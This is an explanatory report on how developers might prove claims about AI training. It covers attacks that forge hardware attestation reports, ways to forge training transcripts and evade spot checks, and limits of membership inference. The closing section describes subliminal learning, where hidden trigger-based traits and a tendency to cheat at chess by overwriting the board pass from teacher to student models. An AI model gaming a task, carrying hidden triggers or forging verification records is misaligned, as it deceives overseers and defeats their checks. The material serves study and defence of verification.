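"Semantic Remote Attestation" (2004) proposed attesting to a program's properties rather than to its exact code. A trusted layer of software, known as a virtual machine, would run the program, examine it and report whether it obeyed certain rules. The paper describes a prototype tested on a file-sharing protocol and on a system that distributes computing work among many machines.

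For the X-ray firm, a conventional report would state that training program version 3.2 had started. A property report could state that the program, whatever its version, could not open a network connection. The hospital could act on the property report more easily because it wouldn't need to know every version of the program. But it would have to trust the virtual machine to check the property correctly, and it would still need a conventional hash to identify that virtual machine. "Semantic" here refers only to the program's behavior, not to whether the labels it reads are right.

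### Forged reports from trusted machines

A secure processor can detect little of what someone does to the rest of the server. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit this by placing a small device between the processor and its memory.

Researchers used the WireTap attack to extract a secret attestation key from an Intel machine "in fully trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). Battering RAM worked against both Intel and AMD processors with a $50 device, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

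Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup. With an extracted Intel key, they could sign a report for any program, including one running with no protection. They also presented a report from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while passing the checks. This result is directly relevant to training claims because developers train most large models on graphics processors.

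The weakness comes from a compromise Intel made to protect more memory. Its earlier secure hardware for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes, while its server version protects up to a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel adopted encryption that always produces the same scrambled result for the same data at the same location. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values and work back to a key. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no software update can change this on existing processors.

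Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against people with physical access. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025) pointed to a 2021 document that stated this limit. It also advised relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Intel's announcement on TEE.fail did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no plans for a fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes that the company released in December 2025, as an extra precaution, for another attack that needs physical access.

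The makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server in a guarded data center and worries about other customers. But Chuang and colleagues found that many services use secure hardware so that their users need not trust whoever operates the machine. A hospital checking a training claim can be in the same position as those users. If the X-ray firm trains on a server in its own office, the firm making the claim can also open the server's case. The same report would be stronger evidence if the firm had rented the server from a cloud company that kept the firm's staff away from it.

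De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, attacked secure hardware with a device that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing. They could forge attestation reports on Intel's newer secure hardware. An attacker needs both the device and control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

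Two other attacks from 2026, Fabricked and Mior, work against AMD processors without any added device. Both interfere with how the processor routes memory requests. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud operator can leave critical memory protections switched off and then forge valid attestation reports.

| Attack | Year | Needs a device in the server? | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
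| WireTap | 2025 | Yes | Extracts an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Yes | Can expose Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Yes | Extracts an Intel key and forges reports |
| DDRop | 2026 | Yes | Forges Intel reports |
| Fabricked | 2026 | No | Forges AMD reports |
| Mior | 2026 | No | Forges AMD reports |

Fabricked and Mior are software attacks, so AMD can't exclude them from its promise on the ground that they need physical access. AMD's technology is meant to protect customers from the cloud operator's software. In the case of Fabricked, Tom's Hardware notes that AMD's own threat model treats the motherboard's startup software as untrusted because cloud providers control it. Software attacks are also easier to carry out on many machines at once, since nobody has to visit each server.

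A verifier can be misled even when the hardware is intact. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that, when attestation is combined with an encrypted internet connection, an attacker can show the client a report from a genuine server while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The hospital would then have a correct report about the genuine server's software but might be sending its X-rays to the compromised server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection and that none prevented the attack. The affected products include the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

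Operators have begun to add evidence about the machine's surroundings. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services now check that a processor is in a recognized cloud data center, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so a relying party can tell who controls a machine. These measures would make the TEE.fail attack much harder for the X-ray firm, but they rely on the data center's guards and records, which the processor can't measure. They also don't protect against a dishonest cloud operator who uses an attack like Mior.

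Outsiders also know less about graphics processors than about the main processors in these attacks. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's secure hardware and describe proprietary components and undocumented functions that make the company's security claims hard to verify. A hospital that receives a report from such a processor should therefore ask where the machine was during training and who had access to it.

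## Proving that a model came from a stated training run

A report from secure hardware can show that a genuine processor loaded the firm's training program. It doesn't show that the program finished running on the 100,000 listed images or produced the model file the hospital received. Signing the image list together with the model file doesn't prove that the model was trained on those images, since the firm could have bought the model from a competitor. To establish that, a verifier needs evidence about the computation that produced the model from the images.

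### One update at a time

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters. At each step, the software shifts them slightly to reduce the model's errors on a small group of examples, called a batch. From one step to the next it also keeps some working figures, such as running averages of recent shifts, which make up the optimizer state. One step, or update, follows this rule:

next parameters, next optimizer state = *f*(current parameters, current optimizer state, batch)

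The update rule *f* includes settings such as the size of the shifts. If the input includes any random numbers used, the same input should always give the same result.

Suppose the X-ray firm uses batches of 100 images and goes through its dataset ten times. The run claim then becomes a chain of smaller claims, one for each of the run's 10,000 updates. A verifier can test any one of them by repeating that update, but needs a training transcript. The transcript records the data in order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

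A verifier with a full transcript could repeat the whole run. But *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every developer would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need much less computation than training.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

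Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the first well-known scheme, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, reasoning that only the party that trained it would have a convincing transcript. The verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result is close to the later one.

It can't demand an exact match, because hardware may order and round its arithmetic slightly differently each time. A later version of the test therefore measures a relative error:

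error = distance between retrained and claimed checkpoint ÷ average distance moved since the previous checkpoint

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is small.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts, and Choi and colleagues summarize them. A forger who has somebody else's finished model can choose supposedly random starting parameters that lie close to it, so that only a short stretch of training remains. A forger can also construct artificial batches, or add faint noise to real images, so that each update moves the parameters toward the stolen model. Every segment then passes the retraining test because the updates do follow the rule, even though the transcript doesn't describe the computation that originally produced the model.

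*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using transcripts for a different purpose, which is to let governments check that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for forbidden training runs. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters held in their memory. The developer would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot, and inspectors would verify that retraining from the transcript leads to the same parameters. A developer could still write a false transcript, but it would have to fit snapshots that the developer had not chosen.

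Choi and colleagues then defined proof of training data, the problem that matters most for the X-ray firm. A trainer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model, and the proof must resist forgery even if the trainer would use more computing power to forge it than to train the original model. To block the known attacks, they require the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data.

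They also found a cheap test that covers every segment of the run. Models briefly memorize what they have just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the test computes:

memorization(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen examples − error on *d*

In experiments with the GPT-2 and Pythia language models, this value was highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on *d*, and then declined. If the firm claims to have used certain images between checkpoints 40 and 41 but skipped half of them, the skipped images will look like unseen ones at checkpoint 41. The verifier needs only a small sample from each segment, and the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for the training run.

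The test is much worse at detecting added data. If the firm trains on all its declared images and secretly adds others, the declared images still show the expected rise, and the verifier has no reason to test the undeclared ones. *Training Witnesses* reports low detection rates for this method when extra data are added. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic, and write that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points.

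### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, describes a way to check updates during the run. A small attesting program runs beside the training software and writes a signed record of each update. The record contains fingerprints of the parameters and hashes of the optimizer state from before and after the update, along with hashes of the batch. It also contains the hash of the previous record, so changing or deleting one record breaks the chain. The program signs each record with a new key, derives the next key from it and never uses the old one again, so someone who steals the current key cannot rewrite earlier records.

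The fingerprint after one update must equal the fingerprint before the next. Otherwise the firm could carry out a genuine update, swap in a different model and continue from there.

Once both fingerprints are in the record, the program decides at random whether to replay the update. This order means the firm has to commit to its result before it can know whether the program will check it. In the main tests, the program replayed 1% of updates. To replay an update, it applies the declared update rule to the same parameters, optimizer state and batch. It then compares the new fingerprint and the complete optimizer state with the recorded ones. It also picks one parameter at random and compares its exact value.

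The verifier reads the chain of records from beginning to end, checking the signatures, links and replay results, and then confirms that the delivered model's fingerprint appears in the chain. This process doesn't require the verifier to retrain anything.

### The parameter sketch

The fingerprint has to be quick to compute, because the program needs it at every update. It also has to tolerate tiny rounding differences, since the verifier may compute it again on other hardware. *Training Witnesses* uses a sketch, which is the product of each table of parameters and a fixed random table *Q* with far fewer columns:

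sketch = parameters × *Q*

Suppose one row of the table has 1,000 parameters and *Q* has 10 columns, so the row's sketch has 10 numbers. If the firm adds a change δ to the row, the sketch stays the same only if δ × *Q* = 0, which is a set of ten equations. Because *Q* is random, a change to ten or fewer parameters practically never satisfies all ten, so a hidden change has to involve at least eleven. In general, a change to a row must alter at least *l* + 1 parameters to leave a sketch with *l* columns the same. Changing more parameters makes it a little more likely that the randomly chosen parameter will reveal the change.

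The paper proves that the whole scheme is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest run always passes. Soundness means that a run with *k* altered updates passes with a probability no higher than a stated limit, which falls as *k* grows.

### How much a spot check catches

A simple formula gives a good idea of what random replays can achieve. Suppose the program replays each update with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes an altered update. One altered update then escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is:

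1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Altered updates | Chance of detection at *p* = 1% | Chance of detection at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 460 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so the program would be just as likely to catch one of 460 altered updates in a run of a million as in the X-ray firm's run of 10,000. The altered updates would make up less than 0.05% of the longer run, compared with nearly 5% of the firm's. A firm that made up the entire run would have practically no chance of passing.

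A firm is much more likely to escape detection if it needs to alter only a few updates. Suppose it wants to add 250 undeclared X-rays. The chance of detection is 92% if it puts one into each of 250 batches, but 3% if it packs them all into three. *Training Witnesses* reports near-certain detection of added, removed and swapped text in the amounts that earlier studies found sufficient to poison a model, but in those tests the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run.

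The formula also doesn't account for the size of an alteration. The firm could train honestly for 9,999 updates and substitute a purchased model in the last one, and a 1% replay rate would catch this only one time in 100. The verifier can address this fairly simply by requiring a replay of the final updates and by looking for sudden jumps, as Choi and colleagues do when they plot how far the parameters move between checkpoints.

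A cheating firm could also benefit from restarting. With 460 altered updates, it would pass about once in 100 attempts, so it might keep trying until it passed. *Training Witnesses* therefore has the verifier register each attempt under a fresh random number and count an abandoned run as a failure.

In the worst case, a replay can miss an altered update. If the firm hides a change from the sketch and leaves the optimizer state correct, only the check of a randomly chosen parameter can reveal it. In a model with 100 million parameters, one replay in 100,000 would reveal a hidden change to 1,000 of them. The limit the paper proves allows for this case, so it is far weaker than the figures in the table, which assume that a replay always exposes an altered update.

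The researchers tried to exploit this gap themselves. They searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter language model that would alter its behavior on chosen texts without changing the sketch or the model's other behavior. The sketch detected every result they plotted, and large changes on the chosen texts also damaged the model's behavior on its training texts. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and one style of attack, and they don't replace the missing proof.

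### What the record costs and what it assumes

The researchers tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, with 2.02 billion parameters on two Nvidia processors, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. These figures come from training spread over several processors, where the system can copy data while the processors wait for each other. In a short test with the smallest model, the training error was identical to the last digit with and without the system.

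The most important assumption is that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify the attesting program. This is a strong assumption because the program runs on the trainer's own machine, where the trainer controls the training code, memory and storage. *Training Witnesses* hides the signing key inside deliberately scrambled software, an approach known as white-box cryptography, rather than protecting it with secure hardware. If the X-ray firm extracted the key, it could sign records of updates and replays that never took place, and the calculated odds of spot checks catching it would no longer apply.

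The researchers call the scrambled program an engineering assumption and say that they did not carry out a full professional security audit. They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and told it to produce a valid record of a model that had trained on undeclared data, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. A determined firm would have more time and could use better tools, so this result is weak evidence of how long the program would resist attack. The paper describes a slower version that replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs, and the paper's formal guarantees depend on attestation of that strength.

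The verifier must also have the starting parameters, because a firm could otherwise begin with a model that had already learned from undeclared images. If the X-ray firm starts from a general image model, as many developers do, the record covers only the training after that point. The update rule must be small, since a large training program could have a million X-rays hidden in its code. The system therefore measures the size of the compiled program.

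### Proving every step in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The firm first publishes a commitment, a short value like a hash that fixes the images and parameters but doesn't disclose them. Its software then rewrites the training arithmetic as a long list of equations. A randomized test lets the verifier confirm that committed values satisfy all the equations, without seeing the values. A false proof passes with only negligible probability, even if just one update is wrong, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a program or a chip on the firm's premises.

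The drawback is the computation needed to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023) claims to present the first such proof for deep learning, and attributes the lack of earlier work to the heavy computation and complex operations in training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves that a committed model resulted from correct training on a committed dataset. Kaizen extends the proof after each update, so the number of updates doesn't have to be set in advance.

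*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the X-ray firm's 10,000 updates would take about 104 days. A hospital might accept that delay for a medical product that stays in use for years, but the firm would face the same delay each time it retrained the model.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reduce the cost by proving less. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. With a common technique called LoRA, developers freeze the original parameters and train only two small added tables, *A* and *B*, for each large table *W*:

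output = (*W* + *BA*) × input

The proof covers the updates to the small tables. It shows that the released model was trained from a public starting model using a declared training program, and that each batch came from the committed dataset. The dataset commitment is a Merkle tree in which each entry combines an example, its label and details such as its source and license. When the researchers secretly changed a setting such as the learning rate, the proof failed immediately.

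Proving one update took 16.8 seconds with smaller added tables and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 updates would take about 47 hours, or less if several machines shared the work. Software then combines all the proofs into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. The training has to use simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

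This kind of proof would suit the X-ray firm if it adapted a well-known public model, but it would not help if the hospital had doubts about the public model itself.

The firm might also object to how much it would have to disclose. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because the public proof or the checking program essentially contains it. The images and parameters stay private, but the firm would reveal its training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

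### A design for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the high computational overhead of zero-knowledge training proofs comes from how researchers have built them and isn't inherent in the method. In the paper's comparison of earlier systems, none had handled a model larger than about 13 billion parameters. At that size, a system called VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove a single LoRA update.

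Earlier systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one AI processors normally perform. Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, but AI processors round after each operation, so even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. A firm that trained its model in the ordinary way could not use these earlier systems to prove exactly how it got its parameters. The new design would prove the rounding as well.

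One method of proving that a model came from a stated training run would work in three stages. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting parameters and the procedure, and can keep the procedure itself secret. During training, the developer's processors continually hash intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor records the traffic between the machines. The auditor can then pick a training update and some entries in its tables of numbers, and the developer must prove in zero knowledge that these entries are correct. Without the recording device, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

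The spot-check formula also applies to the entries in a table. If at least 1% of them are wrong and the auditor samples 4,605, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. A forger who altered fewer entries would be more likely to escape detection. The design therefore gives up proving every operation to keep the overhead at a level developers might accept.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would cost between 2% and 10% more. Most of the increase comes from making the processors round the same way each time. The final proof would be about 200 kilobytes.

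| System | What it proves | Cost | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Every update of a training run | About 15 minutes per update | VGG-11, an image network |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Every update of a LoRA run | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update | Language model with LoRA tables |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One LoRA update | About 250 seconds | 13 billion parameters |
| Peigné-Lefebvre design (2026) | Sampled parts of a full training run | Estimated 2% to 10% of training cost | Not yet built |

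The word "possible" in the paper's title is therefore a forecast. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The one they consider riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each parameter. Nobody has yet done this for a complete language model in the arithmetic that processors actually use. If it turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

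Faulty hardware is another open problem. Processors occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate this would happen 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and a single flip looks the same as deliberate tampering. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, but a verifier who tolerates occasional errors gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes among them.

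Other designers are waiting to see how zero-knowledge proofs develop. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning random samples of the work on isolated machines, with the proofs as its "tentative plan B".

### Proofs of the result instead of the run

Some systems with "proof of training" in their name don't prove that any training took place. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates proofs that each update followed the rule from proofs that certify only some property of the training or its result. In zkLLMPoT, for example, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For the operations that the prototype covers, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't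 depend on the length of the training run because the proof covers only the finished model's performance. Liang and colleagues say so, but a buyer who sees only the name could easily misunderstand what is proved. The X-ray firm could produce such a proof even if it had bought its model from a competitor.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, also avoid proving the whole run. They instead prove that the model is close to the best possible solution for the committed data. This ties the model to the dataset, but not to a particular sequence of updates.

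### What a perfect proof would say

Suppose all these difficulties disappeared and the X-ray firm could, with little compute, give the hospital a flawless proof of its entire training run. The proof would establish that this procedure, applied to these bytes from this starting point, produced these parameters. That would settle the firm's claim about the run, and the hospital could rule out that the firm had put its name on somebody else's model.

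But the bytes would include any wrong labels, and the proof would confirm only that the software had learned from them correctly.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard idealized model of hashing, that zero-knowledge proofs cannot exist for all computations that depend on outside answers, such as a person's judgment or the result of an experiment. But efficient proofs become possible if the outside source signs each answer. The firm could ask its radiologists to sign every label, then prove, without revealing any patient's image, that it had trained only on signed labels. The hospital would know that a radiologist had labeled image 4,017 "pneumonia" and that the model had learned from that label, but it would still have to check whether the patient had pneumonia.

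## Proving that nothing else was used in training

The X-ray firm needs a complete training record to support its exclusivity claim. But every line in a record can be accurate even if the record omits a file used in training. Likewise, checking every entry in a ledger won't reveal a cash sale that nobody wrote down.

Some developers claim that they used no copyrighted books, no test questions, or no more than a certain amount of computing. A single counterexample would refute such a claim. Evidence for or against it comes from both the finished model and the training run.

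### Asking the finished model

Membership inference uses a model's behavior to test whether a particular record was in its training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a threat to privacy. They trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's answers differ between examples it was trained on and new ones, and tried this on data that included hospital discharge records. Many later tests just measure the model's error on the record. If the error is unusually low, the record was probably in the training set.

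A hospital that suspected the firm of using its scans could run such a test. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a positive result would not be convincing evidence, because nobody could say how often the test accuses an innocent developer:

false positive rate = Pr(test says "used" | model trained without the record)

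To measure this rate, the hospital would have to train many models the way the firm did, but without the scan, and count the false alarms. An outsider usually doesn't know the training procedure or the rest of the data, and training many copies of a large model would cost too much.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to test the model on records it can't have seen, such as news articles published after its training ended. These mention later events, which alone may make them harder to predict. Another is to compare a published text with drafts the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an unused name such as "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of what other people have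 written about Harry Potter.

They accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular data. The first is a canary, a random string that the data's owner plants before anyone collects the data. If the owner drew it from *N* equally likely strings, and the model ranks it among the *k* most familiar of them, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. A canary in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore gives a rate of at most 1%. The second is a watermark, which spreads a similar random signal through a whole text. The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Any of these could reveal a source that a developer left off its list, but failing to find them doesn't show that the list is complete.

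Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and their order. The stage was 50 billion tokens (word fragments) long, and they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, choosing by coin flip. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order except for the swaps, so they could compare the two models, which outsiders normally can't do.

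Even with a twin model for comparison, the main test detected only 3.8% of new documents that the tested model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined test with a separate threshold for each type of document detected 31.4%. Tests without a comparison model did little better than chance.

With detection rates this low, a negative result is only weak evidence that a document wasn't used. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer used a document, a negative result should lower that estimate to 49.3% when the detection rate is 3.8%, and to about 41% when it is 31.4%. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, also warns that a negative result doesn't prove exclusion and that such an audit can't identify a model's complete training set.

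The test worked much better on collections. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate. A comparison model trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well as the twin, needing 14 pairs. Repetition also helped, and the test began to catch most individual papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. The X-ray firm goes through its images ten times, so an undeclared scan might leave a clearer trace, if image classifiers behave like this language model. A hospital with a batch of suspect scans, similar scans that the firm can't have used, and a close comparison model could test its suspicion fairly well, but it would still have no test for sources it didn't suspect.

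### Unused files that look used

Membership tests can also wrongly flag a file as training data when the developer left it out. News agencies' stories appear in many newspapers with small edits, so a model may have trained on one version and not another. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on news articles and applied a standard test, set to a 1% false positive rate. When the training set contained a near-duplicate of an absent article, the test wrongly flagged the absent article 99.7% of the time.

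The overall false positive rate depends on how common such near-duplicates are. If a share π of the absent articles have one in the training set, the rate is:

(1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%

With π at 10%, it is already about 10.9%. Filtering out near-duplicates didn't solve the problem, because the less similar versions that passed the filter still caused false alarms in more than 90% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested image classifiers, which are closer to the X-ray model. They made slightly altered copies of the pictures that membership tests could detect most easily, and trained on those copies. Adding the originals to the training data then made little detectable difference. The test's advantage fell from 0.55 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. They recommend that auditors who can't rule out near-duplicates report only that the model was trained on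 this *family* of content. That may be enough for a patient who refused permission, since a cropped copy of the scan is still the patient's scan. It may not be enough in a copyright dispute, because the developer could have licensed one newspaper's version of a story and been accused of copying another's.

### Different data, nearly the same model

An auditor with the model's parameters and a full training transcript can still be wrong about which data was used. Each update depends on the average of the changes computed from the examples in a batch, and different batches can produce nearly the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call deliberately exploiting this "forging" in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The paper is about machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of some data from a model, for example because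 a person has withdrawn consent.

Suppose the X-ray firm trained on a patient's scan and wants to deny it. It keeps every checkpoint in its transcript and replaces only the batches that contained the scan. The forged transcript passes if, at every step:

distance(next checkpoint, *f*(current checkpoint, replacement batch)) ≤ ε

Here *f* is the update rule, and ε is the error the verifier tolerates to allow for rounding. The firm has an easier task than a thief who steals a finished model. The thief must invent a whole transcript, while the firm already has a genuine one and needs to change only a few steps.

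Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one that best reproduced the original update. The errors were below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ with large enough batches. They concluded that neither the parameters nor the log can prove that a data point was absent, and that an auditor has to verify the training procedure itself. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applied the idea to membership inference, where a developer forges a log to rebut a claim that it used a record.

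Later work found forging harder than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results vary when an update is honestly repeated, and compared that variation with the errors forgeries leave. The result depended on how much of the batch the forger replaced and on the number format. The formats tested included bfloat16, which stores numbers less precisely to save time and memory.

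| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forgery error compared with honest noise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | At best, about the same or 10 times larger |

A verifier can therefore detect most existing forgeries, but only by setting the error limit ε correctly. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a verifier who sees noise of 10⁻⁸ on one type of graphics processor and sets ε to that value. An honest developer who had trained on another type could fail the check, because differences between the two can reach 10⁻⁶. Baluta and colleagues had argued for tolerating no error. That works if the verifier has the original hardware and software and turns off certain speed optimizations. Suliman and colleagues also measured zero error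 under those conditions.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question mathematically. They asked what volume of all possible data points would imitate a given update to within ε, and proved, under certain conditions, that it shrinks at least as fast as:

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2)

In this formula, *d* is the number of values in a data point and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the limit 10,000-fold, and an X-ray has far more than ten values. Someone picking data at random would almost never find a forgery, but a forger would search for one, and Dixit and colleagues accept that a search can succeed. They expect the resulting data to be odd enough for statistical tests to detect.

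That expectation is weakest for near-duplicates. A second scan of the patient taken a minute later might produce almost the same update as the first, and it would look ordinary. Hiding a whole undeclared dataset by forging therefore looks very difficult with known methods, but hiding a single scan is plausible.

### Searching a complete record

A firm can't forge the transcript after training if a trustworthy program records a hash of each batch during the run. If the record also starts from verified initial parameters and accounts for every update, as in *Training Witnesses*, a file that isn't in the record wasn't used in the run. A verifier can then check the exclusivity claim against the record. *Training Witnesses* offers this check for excluded data when the verifier has access to both the training data and the model.

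Banaei and colleagues needed documents that OLMo had not been trained on, so they compared their candidates with all 13 parts of its published training data, 8.3 tebibytes in total. They looked for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidates. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

### Equivalent content

Exact matching can miss a paraphrased chapter, which may not share a single long passage with the original, and will almost certainly miss a translation. Membership tests often miss paraphrases too. Liu and colleagues trained on paraphrases of articles but not on the articles themselves, and a test with a 5% false positive rate flagged only 10% of the originals, although paraphrases had more effect under heavier training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers an accused developer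 who paraphrases texts on purpose. Judges can't observe the original training corpus, so useful evidence has to hold up even when the texts were paraphrased, and the paper finds that current tests depend mainly on wording and similar surface features.

Synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates, creates a larger gap. Suppose a clinic refuses to let the X-ray firm use its scans. The firm trains a first model on them anyway, has it generate artificial X-rays, and uses those to train the model it sells. A flawless record of the second run would show that none of the clinic's scans went into it, even though the model was trained on data derived from them.

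The hospital might hope to find traces of the clinic's scans by examining the artificial images, but experiments with language models suggest that this could fail. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

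1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those numbers without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions along the lines of "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

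With wolves as the favorite, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best case with the model's standard settings, even though nobody reading the numbers used in training would have found any reference to wolves.

The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, and the effect weakened when LoRA's added tables were too small or too large. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. The effect also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. Replacing the instruction used in training ("You are Qwen...") with one that named ChatGPT lowered the wolf figure from 50.4% to 19.9%.

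Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that traits other than a taste for animals can pass from teacher to student this way. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student trained only on numbers, yet answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. When the teacher hadn't been steered toward cheating, students tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. All the students in these experiments used LoRA, so the results don't refute the finding that the effect vanishes with full training.

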